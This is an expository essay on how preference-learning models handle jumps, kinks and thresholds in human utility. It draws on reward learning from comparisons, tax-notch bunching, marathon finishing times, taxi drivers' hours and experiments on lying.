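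A second observation can settle which. If roadworks add 4 minutes to the detour and she now takes it on only 30 mornings in 100, then β(w − 8) = −0.85. The two equations give β ≈ 0.95 and w ≈ 7.1. This works only because the model assumes that she dislikes every extra minute equally. If the extra 4 minutes also make her late for work, the program will treat her dislike of being late as dislike of the minutes themselves, and both estimates will be wrong.

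The program can estimate the size of w only because the driver's choices are noisy. As β grows, the model approaches one in which the driver never errs, and in that limit, taking the 14-minute detour shows only that w is at least 4. Larian and colleagues treat comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in the same way, as choices between sequences of actions. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most when there were five pieces of feedback, and comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited. Even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave some ambiguity.

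The logistic rule requires a separate assumption about which quantity people are comparing. Earlier work on learning from comparisons of short clips of behaviour nearly always assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

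Suppose an agent is 5 steps from a goal and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the older model predicts that people will choose each equally often. But the first clip leaves the agent 3 steps from the goal and the second leaves it 7 steps away. Their regrets are 0 and 4, and the logistic rule applied to regret predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

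Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simple grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that better matched what people preferred. They also proved that, with unlimited data generated by regret, a learner can recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Summed reward lacks this guarantee in several cases, including when people choose without noise. But the regret model makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

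### Where smoothness enters

The noise distribution makes the chance of choosing an option a smooth function of its utility, but it doesn't determine how utility depends on money or any other outcome. Suppose the tenant who needs $1,000 chooses between a sure sum and a gamble with a 6-in-11 chance of $1,000. The gamble has a utility of 0.6, and her utilities are in units that fit the logistic rule. She takes a sure $999.99 about 38% of the time and a sure $1,000 about 62% of the time. Her choice frequencies jump at $1,000, just as her utility does, and a researcher with enough data could see the jump.

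A different kind of noise would hide the jump. Suppose the tenant judges the sum by the thickness of a roll of notes, with a typical error of $5. She will then mistake $995 for enough about 16% of the time and judge $1,000 to be too little half of the time, so her choice frequencies rise gradually even though her utility jumps. A researcher who attributes all the noise to utility will mistake her errors in judging the sum for a gradual rise in utility.

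The logistic curve is therefore a claim about how people choose rather than about what they value, and researchers can partly test it on choice frequencies. Which curve they use matters most for extreme preferences. If someone chooses A over B 95% of the time, the estimated utility gap is 1.64 standard deviations of the noise on Thurstone's normal curve and 1.62 on the logistic curve. If she chooses B only once in a million times, the gap is 4.8 on the normal curve and 7.6 on the logistic. Hardly any dataset has enough choices to show which curve is right for preferences this strong.

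Researchers assume much more about values when they choose the *functional form*, the type of function they fit. In a linear model, utility is a weighted sum of features, and the assumption about values lies in which features are included. Utility changes smoothly with each feature, but the features themselves can jump. The driver's reward drops by w as soon as her route passes the school, because the researcher included a feature for that. A linear model could represent the tenant exactly if it had a feature for "has the whole rent", but not if its only feature were money.

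A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how closely the utilities of two outcomes are correlated, depending on how far apart they are. The most common kernel sets the correlation at exp(−d²/2L²), where d is the distance and L is a length the researcher chooses. Suppose she sets L at $50 and the standard deviation of utility at 1. Before any data come in, the difference in utility between $999.99 and $1,000 then has a standard deviation of 0.0002, so the tenant's jump of 1 is 5,000 standard deviations. Taken literally, the model treats such a jump as practically impossible. Most researchers who use the kernel probably don't believe that. They want the answers about $950 to inform the estimate at $960, and they accept that the estimate will be wrong near a jump. A researcher who suspects a jump can use a kernel that allows rougher functions or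 a break at an unknown point.

The usual kinds of neural network compute continuous functions of their numerical inputs, though some of these functions have many kinks. The functions can also be steep enough to approximate a jump as closely as needed to fit the data. For text, continuity hardly restricts the network. "She paid the rent" and "she nearly paid the rent" are separate inputs, and a large enough network can give them any two scores. How the network generalises to sentences it hasn't been trained on matters more, and continuity alone doesn't determine that.

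Regularisation is mainly a tool for choosing among functions that fit the data about equally well. It becomes a claim about values if the researcher interprets the penalty as a prior belief. Glickman notes that ridge regularisation is equivalent to assuming that utilities follow a normal distribution around zero. Under either interpretation, ridge shrinks large gaps but doesn't specifically make the utilities of neighbouring outcomes similar. A ridge penalty on separate utilities for $999.99 and $1,000 would shrink the tenant's jump without removing it. To smooth it out, the penalty would have to apply to differences between neighbours or to the slope.

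The type of penalty often matters little when options win some comparisons and lose others. Glickman fitted the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, in which every team lost sometimes, using ridge regularisation and two versions of the invented-games method. With suitable settings, all three gave very similar team strengths. But a person may never waver on her most important preferences, and for those the penalty matters a great deal.

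### How averages hide jumps

Consider a large city of tenants who are all like the first one except that their rents differ. Most rents are close to $1,000, and they thin out towards $900 and $1,100, so that an eighth are below $950, half are below $1,000 and seven eighths are below $1,050. Each tenant's utility jumps by a little over 1 at her own rent. The average does not jump anywhere:

| Money | Tenant whose rent is $1,000 | Average over all tenants |
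|---|---|---|
| $900 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| $950 | 0.095 | 0.220 |
| $1,000 | 1.100 | 0.600 |
| $1,050 | 1.105 | 0.980 |
| $1,100 | 1.110 | 1.110 |

The average is smooth because each extra dollar takes only a few more tenants past their thresholds. At $1,000, the next dollar adds about 0.01 to the average. It saves about one tenant in a hundred from eviction and adds 0.0001 to the utility of each of the others.

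This smooth curve shows the average across the city's tenants, so a government that plans to give every tenant the same sum can use it to calculate the average benefit. But it doesn't describe any individual tenant. At $1,000 the average is 0.6, while every tenant is at either 0.1 or 1.1.

The same arithmetic applies to one tenant if a learner doesn't know her rent. Suppose the learner's probabilities for her threshold match the spread of rents in the city. Every utility function it considers has a jump, but the expected utility at each sum is the average in the table, so it is smooth. This smoothness comes from the learner's ignorance and shrinks as it learns more. If the tenant keeps her flat with only $960 in hand, the learner can rule out every threshold above $960. Someone who reads the expected utility as the tenant's own utility would conclude that with $1,000 she gets about half the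 benefit of paying the rent, which is false under every utility function the learner considers.

Choice frequencies alone can't distinguish one person's wavering from disagreement between people. If 95 of 100 answers favour A over B, they may come from one person who wavers or from 100 people with fixed preferences, 95 for A and 5 for B. The logistic rule gives a utility gap of 2.94 in both cases, although no individual in the second case has a gap of that size.

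### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who is answering, which standard they are applying or the noise in their judgement. Thurstone's model is the special case in which the hidden context is a separate, normally distributed error for each option.

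If researchers compare every pair of options equally often and have unlimited data, the logistic fit ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. So the fit puts B above A, although most people prefer A. Without C, it would put A above B.

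The fit can also fail to reflect how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 0.1 in utility from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.92, but if all users answer according to their own interest, 80% of the answers favor leaving the information out, and its fitted utility is 1.39 lower than that of the alternative. They propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In an experiment on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, this method detected where the two standards conflicted. In the city of tenants, it could in principle show that scores at $1,000 cluster around two values.

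Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a more general answer. The Bradley–Terry model fits choice frequencies exactly if the odds for every pair are a ratio of two strengths, one for each option. If no strengths fit, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted frequencies are closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

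Because of this weighting, the utility estimates can depend on which pairs researchers ask about. Suppose the person who hates regret chooses lottery B over A, C over B, and A over C, each 80% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the closest model gives the lotteries equal utility and predicts an even split for each pair. If nobody asks her about A and C, the model fits perfectly, with B's utility 1.39 above A's and C's 1.39 above B's. It then predicts that she will choose C over A 94% of the time, but she does so only 20% of the time. A good fit to the pairs researchers asked about is therefore weak evidence about the others.

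The model can fit perfectly without reflecting anyone's utility. Pukdee and colleagues show that it always fits if the preferred and rejected responses come from independent sources. For example, a company might use one program to write good responses and another to write bad ones, and label the good ones as preferred. The score of a response is then the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the first program is to produce it than the second. A response that the first program is ten times as likely to produce gets a score of 2.3, whether or not any reader would find it much better.

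The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle or a population with different views, but these failures are unrelated to continuity. The model assigns a separate utility to each option, so it allows the tenant's utilities of 0.1 for $999.99 and 1.1 for $1,000 just as it allows any other pair of numbers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study the second problem when the goal is to learn the population's average utility. They show that, for linear utilities and normally distributed comparisons, the standard fit recovers a weighted average that gives more weight to people who waver than to people with firm preferences. The weight depends on the variance of a person's answers, which is 0.25 if she is evenly split on a pair, 0.0475 if she answers the same way 95 times in 100, and 0 if she never wavers.

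In their example, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M. If M is 10, the average utility is −2.3. But the people who gain choose the option 73% of the time and those who lose almost never do, so it wins 51.2% of all comparisons and gets a positive score. If M is 100, the average falls to −29.3 but the score hardly changes.

Aouad and colleagues propose using only which option the majority chose in each comparison, and finding a utility function that agrees with the majority as often as possible. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test on simulated users modelled on real people, where they did not impose symmetry, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. The angle between the estimated and true directions of utility fell from 63° to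 41°, which is still large.

The argument depends heavily on the symmetry assumption, which fails in the paper's own example with 70% and 30%, where the majority also favours the harmful option. It also fails for the tenants. At $950, seven eighths of them are slightly below the average utility and one eighth are far above it. Suppose the alternative is a holiday worth 0.15 to everyone. Average utility is higher with $950, at 0.22, but $950 is worth only 0.095 to seven eighths of tenants, who will vote for the holiday if they choose with little noise. So differing thresholds make average utility smooth, but they can also make a majority vote a poor guide to it.

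*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) presents a method for training software from comparisons when the noise curve, which translates differences in reward into choice probabilities, is unknown. At each step, the method makes a small random change to the program's parameters and asks judges to compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. If a majority prefers the new version, the method moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. It never estimates a utility gap, so it doesn't need a regulariser to set one.

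The method still requires the chance of preferring the better behaviour to rise steadily and smoothly with the difference in reward, and to be symmetric between the two behaviours. The program's expected reward must also be a smooth function of its parameters. Under these and some milder conditions, Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though this need not be the best possible behaviour.

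That last kind of smoothness can occur even when a person's utility has a jump. Suppose a program manages the tenant's savings and can aim for any balance on the first of the month, but the actual balance varies around the target with a standard deviation of $10. Her expected utility is about 0.26 with a target of $990, 0.60 with $1,000 and 0.94 with $1,010. It rises smoothly with the target because the program can't control the balance exactly, even though her utility still jumps at an actual balance of $1,000.

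## Thresholds: telling a jump in value from a kink or a jump in circumstances

If reaching some level makes a large difference to a person, she should often end up exactly at that level and rarely stop just below it. Economists have looked for these patterns in tax returns, race results and taxi drivers' working hours. But a kink in her utility, or the rules she lives under, can produce the same patterns, and in real data the shortage of outcomes just below the level is often hard to see.

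### Where thresholds come from

Many thresholds come from needs and deadlines, such as the tenant's rent or Teddy's television shows in *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*. A traveller who reaches the platform one second late may wait an hour for the next train. She may still value her time quite smoothly, because the timetable causes the jump from a one-second delay to an hour's wait.

Goals are different, because nothing outside the person has to change when she reaches one. A runner who finishes a marathon in 3:59:59 gets the same medal as one who finishes in 4:00:01, but she may be much happier. Psychologists explain this with *reference points*, levels that divide outcomes into gains and losses. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people value an outcome by its distance x from the reference point. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent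 Preferences*, use a common formula for this value:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman used choices between gambles to estimate that α is about 0.88 and λ about 2.25. With these numbers, a gain of $10 is worth 7.6 and a loss of $10 is worth −17.1, and this greater weight on losses is called loss aversion. Because α is less than 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before (*diminishing sensitivity*). The function has a kink at the reference point, where a small loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases, but it has no jump there, because a small enough loss hardly hurts at all.

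Some thresholds come from the limits of perception. Suppose a woman likes her coffee without sugar but can't taste a difference of 1 gram or less. She is indifferent between cups with 0 and 1 gram, and between cups with 1 and 2 grams, yet she prefers 0 grams to 2. Duncan Luce described such preferences in 1956 and called them *semiorders*. In the usual representation, she prefers one cup to another only if its value u is higher by more than a fixed amount, here the amount by which 1 gram of sugar lowers u.

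Her indifference isn't transitive, so no ordinary utility function fits her answers. It would have to give the same number to 0 and 1 gram, and to 1 and 2 grams, and therefore to 0 and 2. But the underlying value u can still be smooth. Her answers change abruptly at a difference of 1 gram because that is where she starts to taste it. A café that added a gram every week could bring her to ten grams, a drink she dislikes, without her noticing a change from one week to the next. An economist who took every "no preference" as proof of equal value would wrongly conclude that she values that drink as much as the one she started with.

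### Piles and gaps

Suppose a worker of type n gains z − z²/(2n) from earning z. The first term is the money and the second is the effort of earning it, which is lower for higher types. One more unit of earnings adds about 1 − z/n, which is positive until z reaches n, so without a goal each worker earns n and gains n/2. Suppose also that types are spread evenly, with 100 workers per unit of n.

Now give all of them a goal of 10, and let reaching it add a jump of 1 to utility. Types above 10 reach it anyway. For a lower type, the cost of earning 10 instead of n is

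n/2 − (10 − 50/n) = (10 − n)²/(2n).

Reaching the goal is worthwhile if this cost is at most 1, which means that n² − 22n + 100 ≤ 0. The lower root is 11 − √21, or about 6.42. Types from 6.42 to 10 therefore earn exactly 10, and types below 6.42 earn n as before, so nobody earns an amount between 6.42 and 10.

Suppose instead that the goal creates a kink, because each unit of earnings below 10 is worth an extra 0.25. One more unit then adds 1.25 − z/n below the goal and 1 − z/n above it. Types below 8 stop at 1.25n, which is less than 10. For types from 8 to 10, earning more is worth the effort only until they reach the goal, so they stop at exactly 10. Earnings have no gap below the goal, because 1.25n takes every value up to 10 as n rises to 8. That range has 80 workers per unit of earnings instead of the previous 100, because the same people are spread over a wider range.

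A gap below the pile therefore looks like the mark of a jump, but diminishing sensitivity can produce one too. Suppose that falling short of the goal by s costs √s. (A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses square roots in its example of a prospect-theory value function.) This function is continuous, but it gets steeper and steeper just below the goal, so stopping there makes little sense. Solving for each type's best choice gives these results:

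| | No goal | Jump | Kink | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers earning exactly 10 | 0 | 358 | 200 | 461 |
| Empty range of earnings | None | 6.42 to 10 | None | 6.93 to 10 |
| Earnings of a type-5 worker | 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 6.30 |

The last row is a better clue than the gap. A jump gives the type-5 worker no reason to try harder, because she benefits only if she reaches 10, and that would take more effort than it is worth to her. Under the kink and the square root, she values every step towards the goal, so she works harder even though she never reaches it. To use this clue, an economist has to know what she would have earned without the goal.

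As with the tenant, a steep slope would fit these data as well as a jump. If the extra 1 were spread evenly between 9 and 10, every worker would make the same choice as with the jump, because anyone who found it worthwhile to go past 9 would go on to 10.

### When the jump is in the rules

Suppose the workers have no goal, but their employer pays a bonus of 1 to anyone who earns 10. A worker of type n who earns 10 then gets 10 − 50/n + 1, the same as when reaching the goal was worth 1 to her. Every worker therefore makes the same choice as before, and the data are identical. An employer could also reproduce the kink by paying 25% more for the first 10 units. To find thresholds in people's values, an economist must therefore know their *choice set*, meaning everything they could get and on what terms. In a review of such research, Kleven (2016) calls a jump in the level of what people can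 get a *notch*, and a change in its slope a kink.

Pakistan's income tax is a good test of what a jump looks like in practice because it had notches of known size. A higher rate applied to a person's whole income, rather than only to the part above a threshold as in most countries. For self-employed people, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one rupee more added about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill (Kleven and Waseem 2012, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*). Someone who earned 305,000 rupees could have worked less and kept more money by earning exactly 300,000. Nobody who likes both money and free time should have an income just above the threshold, whatever else they want.

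Kleven and Waseem used all personal income tax returns for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. They estimated how many people would have reported each income without the notches by fitting a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution further from the notches. Self-employed people piled up sharply at the thresholds, and there were fewer of them just above, but the ranges that should have been empty still held between 50% and 80% of the self-employed people expected there without the notches. Among wage earners, the share was about 90%.

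Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, such as not knowing the rules or being unable to change one's hours. People with more experience of filing returns made the mistake less often. They estimate that without frictions the piles would have been two to five times as large for the self-employed and ten times as large for wage earners. Even these figures probably understate the effect, because people further above a threshold have less to gain by moving, so frictions deter them more easily.

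The lack of a clear gap is weak evidence against a jump, because friction can blur the gap. Kleven and Waseem could measure the friction because they knew the size of each notch, and so could work out the range nobody would choose without friction. An economist who studies private goals doesn't know how much people value reaching them, so she can't tell a small jump from a large one that friction has blurred.

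A pile of reported incomes at a tax threshold can also come from rounding. In Kleven and Waseem's data, nearly 60% of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands, probably because they kept poor records, and the tax thresholds were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analysed the people who didn't round. For the full sample, they subtracted the pile they would expect at an equally round number with no change in tax.

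The best evidence that these thresholds were in the rules came from a 2008 reform that let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one without notches. Having this choice in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. The piles and dips at the old thresholds disappeared, but they should have remained if the thresholds had been in people's values. The new kinks produced no clear response, which fits the small sensitivity to tax rates that Kleven and Waseem estimated. A large pile at a notch therefore needn't mean that people respond strongly to incentives in general.

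People respond to the rules as they understand them, so knowing the real rules isn't always enough. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* applies a model of imprecise choices to South African tax records and concludes that people and firms appear to treat the income at which tax first becomes due as a notch, although it is only a kink. An economist who relied on the tax code would wrongly conclude that these taxpayers have a jump in their values.

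### Four hours and one second

Marathon runners have no tax to avoid, and very few run for money. Allen and colleagues collected 9,524,071 finishing times from 6,831 races between 1970 and 2013. If the value runners place on a finishing time changed smoothly with the time, the number of finishers should change gradually from one minute to the next. But there were 51.4% more finishers in the minute before 3 hours than in the minute after. The difference was 29.6% at 4 hours and 21.7% at 3 hours 30 minutes. Less round marks, such as 3 hours 20 minutes, had smaller differences.

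Marathon times make a clean test because many runners share the same round-number goals. In a survey of runners at 15 American marathons, 86% had a time goal, and about half of those goals were multiples of 30 minutes. If every runner had a different goal, the piles would not be visible in the combined finish times, just as the tenants' separate thresholds were not visible in the city's average.

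Most of the study went into ruling out rewards in the choice set. One possible reward was entry to the Boston Marathon, which most runners can get only by meeting a qualifying time for their age and sex. But 3 hours had not been a qualifying time since 1989. When Allen and colleagues looked only at runners for whom a round number wasn't a qualifying time, their estimates hardly changed. The largest change was at 3 hours 10 minutes, where the excess of finishers in the last four minutes fell from 7.2% to 5.0%.

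Another possible cause of the piles was the pacemakers whom many large races provide for round-number times. The piles also appeared in 3,268 races with fewer than 200 finishers, almost none of which would have had official pacemakers. In large races, runners may cross the start line many minutes after the gun, so two people who run side by side can have different personal times, measured from their own starts. The piles were much larger in personal times, with an excess at 4 hours of 13.4%, compared with 5.7% on the official clock.

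The runners also changed their effort near the end. Most people slow down in the last 2.195 kilometres, but those on pace to finish close to 4 hours slowed by 6–8%, less than the roughly 8–11% for those on pace for 3:45–3:55 or 4:05–4:15. This is good evidence that many runners care about round numbers for their own sake, or at least because of what friends will think. Allen and colleagues admit that they can't separate these two motives. The difference matters because if friends are suddenly more impressed at 3:59, the jump may be in the friends' reactions rather than in the runner's own values.

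The data are much less clear about whether the runners' utility has a jump or a kink. Allen and colleagues could reproduce the piles with the prospect-theory formula and its kink. The best fit at 4 hours had a λ of 1.77, an α of 0.15 and only 6% of runners caring about the goal. Such a low α implies much stronger diminishing sensitivity than Tversky and Kahneman found in the laboratory. A jump produced a similar pattern. As with the type-5 worker's earnings, the main difference was that a kink also speeds up runners who miss the goal, while a jump affects only those who can reach it.

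Runners well behind 4-hour pace didn't make an extra effort, which seems to favour a jump but also fits a continuous function that is steep only near the goal. Some of those runners also probably never had a 4-hour goal or had already given it up. A study by Markle, Wu and others, which Allen and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence. It examined how marathon runners' satisfaction varied with how far they finished from their goals, and found a jump at the goal as well as loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. If satisfaction tracks utility, some runners' preferences do seem to jump, though the study measured satisfaction ratings rather than choices.

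A threshold can move during a single race, whether it is a jump or a kink. At the 2007 Chicago Marathon, temperatures were close to 32°C. Only 3.2% of the runners surveyed met their goals, and the average miss was 51 minutes. Yet the number of finishers still dropped significantly just after 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. Many runners seem to have picked a slower round number once their first goal was out of reach. A utility function based on the goals they reported before the start would have had the threshold in the wrong place by the finish.

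### Do taxi drivers have income targets?

Reference points are harder to find when people don't share them. The best-known dispute among economists is over whether New York taxi drivers stop work for the day when they reach an income target. The drivers choose their own hours, and they earn more per hour on some days than on others. A driver who wants to earn the most for his effort should work longer on good days and go home early on bad ones. A driver with a target of $200 does the reverse, working 10 hours when he makes $20 an hour and 8 hours when he makes $25.

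Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler (1997) compared wages and hours in three samples of drivers. In two of them, drivers worked significantly less when the day's wage was higher. For inexperienced drivers, the elasticity of hours was about −1 on average, so a 1% higher wage went with roughly 1% fewer hours, as a fixed target predicts. Camerer and colleagues concluded that drivers, or at least inexperienced ones, plan one day at a time and quit once they reach a loose daily target.

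Henry Farber disagreed. His 2005 study, *Is tomorrow another day?*, found that when drivers stopped depended mainly on how many hours they had already worked, while the amount they had earned that day had little effect. He attributed the conflict to different methods and to problems with how Camerer and colleagues defined and measured the daily wage. Researchers usually calculate the wage by dividing earnings by hours, so an error in the recorded hours also distorts the wage. If a driver makes $200 in 10 hours but his log shows 11, he seems to have worked longer for a lower wage. Errors like this can make drivers appear to have targets when they don't.

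Farber's later paper, *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), used much better data, covering all trips in the city's taxis from 2009 to 2013. Drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have predicted the higher earnings. The response varied between drivers but was rarely strongly negative, and those who stayed in the job learned to work more on good days. According to a summary by the blog Decision Science News, Farber also found that wages were no higher when it rained and that fewer drivers worked because driving was less pleasant. This contradicts the popular idea that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early.

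Other economists have found evidence for targets in taxi data since Farber's first reply. But his later data are so much more complete that they seem to establish that most drivers don't behave as if they had a fixed daily target. Some may still have one, especially when they are new.

Even an elasticity of exactly −1 would not have shown a jump in value, because a kink at $200 also keeps a driver at $200 over a range of wages. A smooth utility that flattens out quickly has nearly the same effect. If a driver's utility from earning y dollars is proportional to −1/y⁹ and each hour of work has the same cost, his elasticity is −0.9. To rule out such a utility, an economist would need to see a cluster of shifts ending at exactly $200, and even that would not distinguish a kink from a jump.

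### Smooth utility, sudden choices

People can also change their behaviour suddenly without any threshold in their values or in the rules. Suppose a woman is deciding how far from the city centre to live, anywhere from 0 to 10 kilometres. She likes the theatre district at 2 kilometres and the woods at 8, and dislikes the suburbs in between. Her utility at distance x is

−(x − 2)²(x − 8)²/81 + qx.

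The first term is smooth, with equal peaks of 0 at 2 and 8 and a low of −1 halfway between. For each kilometre farther from the centre, q is what she gains from lower rents minus what she loses in travel costs. Her best choice is about 1.99 kilometres from the centre if q is −0.01 and about 8.01 if q is 0.01. A tiny change in rents can therefore make her move 6 kilometres, even though her utility is smooth throughout.

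Claude Berge's *maximum theorem*, from 1959, describes what remains continuous in such cases. It assumes that utility is continuous in both the options and the circumstances, and that the available options form a closed and bounded set that changes continuously with the circumstances. Under these assumptions, much as Xu found for small changes in rewards, the highest utility the person can reach is continuous, but her best option can switch abruptly where two options tie for best. If her best choices approach some option as circumstances approach some point, that option must be among the best at that point. When she always has a single best option, her choice varies continuously.

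In the example, the tie is at q = 0, where 2 and 8 kilometres are equally good. The utility she can reach is about 2q just below that point and about 8q just above it. It has a kink there, although neither her preferences nor the prices have one. If she stays near the theatres when q rises to 0.01, she loses only about 0.06. Such a switch is striking to watch, but she has very little at stake in it. (Whole groups can also change suddenly when none of their members' values jump.)

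This example also leaves a gap. If many people had such preferences but slightly different tastes, they would cluster loosely around 2 and 8 kilometres, with hardly anyone in between. They would not pile up at an exact distance, because people choose slightly different distances when preferences, prices and the spread of tastes are all smooth. If many people do choose exactly the same distance, that suggests a kink or a jump somewhere, or at least a very sharp bend. A gap shows only that people find the middle worse than a move to one side.

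Looking at people who have just missed a goal helps separate a jump in utility from the other cases. Suppose a worker with a goal of 10 has ended up with 9.9 by accident, and someone offers her the missing 0.1 at no further effort. The offer is worth 1.1 to her if her utility has a jump at 10, and 0.2 if the extra 1 comes evenly between 9 and 10. Her earnings alone could not distinguish these two cases. The offer is worth about 0.42 with the square root and 0.125 with the kink. If her employer pays a bonus for reaching 10, the offer could be worth 1.1 even without a jump in her utility, so the economist has to rule out a bonus first. The method also works only for goals that a gift can complete, such as paying the rent, and not for goals such as running a race in under four hours.

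## Commitments and values people refuse to trade

The worker who missed her goal by 0.1 would pay something to make up the difference, but many people say there is no price at which they would lie, give up holy land or let a company clear an old forest. Whether these refusals violate continuity depends on how the commitment works.

### Three ways of not lying

A woman is selling a car that was once in a crash. The buyer asks about accidents, and a false answer would raise the price. Her commitment to honesty could take any of these forms:

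- **A fixed cost.** Each lie costs her the equivalent of $5,000, however slight it is. Her utility has a jump at the first departure from the truth, and a large enough gain outweighs it.
- **A strict priority.** She ranks outcomes by how much she lies in total, and uses money only to break ties.
- **A constraint.** She crosses off every answer she believes to be false, then picks the best of the rest. She never weighs the lie against anything.

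| | Fixed cost | Strict priority | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain grows | She lies for more than $5,000 | She never lies | She never lies |
| The lie gets bigger | It costs her no more than a small one | It is worse, but she refuses small ones too | No difference, if it counts as a lie |
| An answer has a 1% chance of being false | She gives it for more than $50 | She refuses if she has a safe answer | She may give it, since she believes it |
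| Every possible answer is a lie | She tells the most profitable one | She tells the smallest | The rule gives no guidance |
| One lie now would save her from two later | She tells it | She tells it | She refuses |

A person who says she wouldn't lie for any amount of money may still give honesty only finite weight. Suppose money can add at most 1 to her utility and a lie lowers it by 2. She will never lie for money, but she will accept a 1% chance of saying something false for a utility gain of more than 0.02. Someone who gives honesty strict priority over money would refuse that gamble.

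The fixed penalty for lying violates continuity over outcomes if lies can be arbitrarily small, but it satisfies the Archimedean axiom. The strict priority violates that axiom, and no utility function can represent it if the size of a lie can vary continuously. Under the constraint, her values can be smooth over every option she is willing to consider. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats a strict priority and a constraint as different ways of turning several values into one decision.

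If a lie has a utility of minus infinity, a one-in-a-million chance of lying is exactly as bad as certainly lying, so a person has no reason to prefer the smaller risk. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues also doubt that the idea of infinite utility is coherent.

### Lying when nobody can check

In the most common experiment on lying, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns money in proportion to it. Nobody can tell whether a given person lied, but a large group's reports show how far the group departs from honesty. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. When the top payment is $1, honest people would earn 50 cents on average, and people who always claimed the top payment would earn the full dollar. The actual average was 62 cents, so people gave up about three quarters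 of what they could have gained by lying.

Raising the stakes barely changed what people reported. The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. On a scale where 0 is the average expected from honest reports and 1 is the highest possible report, Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar changed reports by −0.005 across studies and by 0.003 within studies. If many people had a fixed cost of lying between a few cents and $50, more of them should have lied as the stakes rose. So people who are honest for a dollar mostly seem to be honest for $50 too. They may follow an absolute rule against lying, or they may have a fixed cost well above $50, such as $1,000.

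The size of people's lies suggests that they don't just lose a fixed amount of utility by lying. If they did, anyone who lied should report a six, since a bigger lie would lose her no more utility. But in almost all the experiments with six outcomes, people reported the second-highest more than a sixth of the time, so some of them must have lied without claiming the largest payment. The loss also doesn't seem to apply only to a person's first lie. If it did, people would have more reason to lie in experiments with up to 50 rounds, because they could lie in every round and incur the loss only once. Reports were lower when people repeated the task.

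Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, people drew a high-paying or low-paying result from an urn and reported it. Raising the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60% increased the share of people who falsely claimed a high-paying draw by almost 30 percentage points. Neither a fixed dislike of lying nor an absolute rule against it depends on how common high-paying draws are, but a false claim looks less suspicious when many people truthfully make the same claim. People also lied less when the computer recorded the real draw.

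Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered passed all the tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. A simple version has a fixed cost of lying plus a cost proportional to the chance that someone who gives that report is lying. The best account of the data therefore includes both a jump in utility and a smooth concern for reputation. Abeler and colleagues assume continuous utility throughout, but this doesn't exclude a fixed cost, because no false report of a die roll can be arbitrarily close to the true number. The results also show that a good many people don't follow an absolute rule against lying. They can't show that nobody does, because the experimenters never learn who the honest people are and $50 is a small temptation.

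### Protected values and taboo trades

Psychologists who ask people directly find many absolute refusals to trade. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used the title term for values that people won't trade for others, especially for money. They proposed that these values come from rules about what a person may do, rather than from how good or bad the results are.

Some evidence suggests that protected values act as constraints on a person's own actions. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) summarises findings that people who hold forests as a protected value say it is wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase affects neither the share price nor what anyone else does. Many say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. People with this protected value are also less willing than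 others to destroy one forest to save several, whereas someone who gave forests strict priority would destroy one to save two. In one of the paper's own experiments, people who protected more values accepted less harm from an action that would prevent a greater harm, but the correlation was modest (−0.35).

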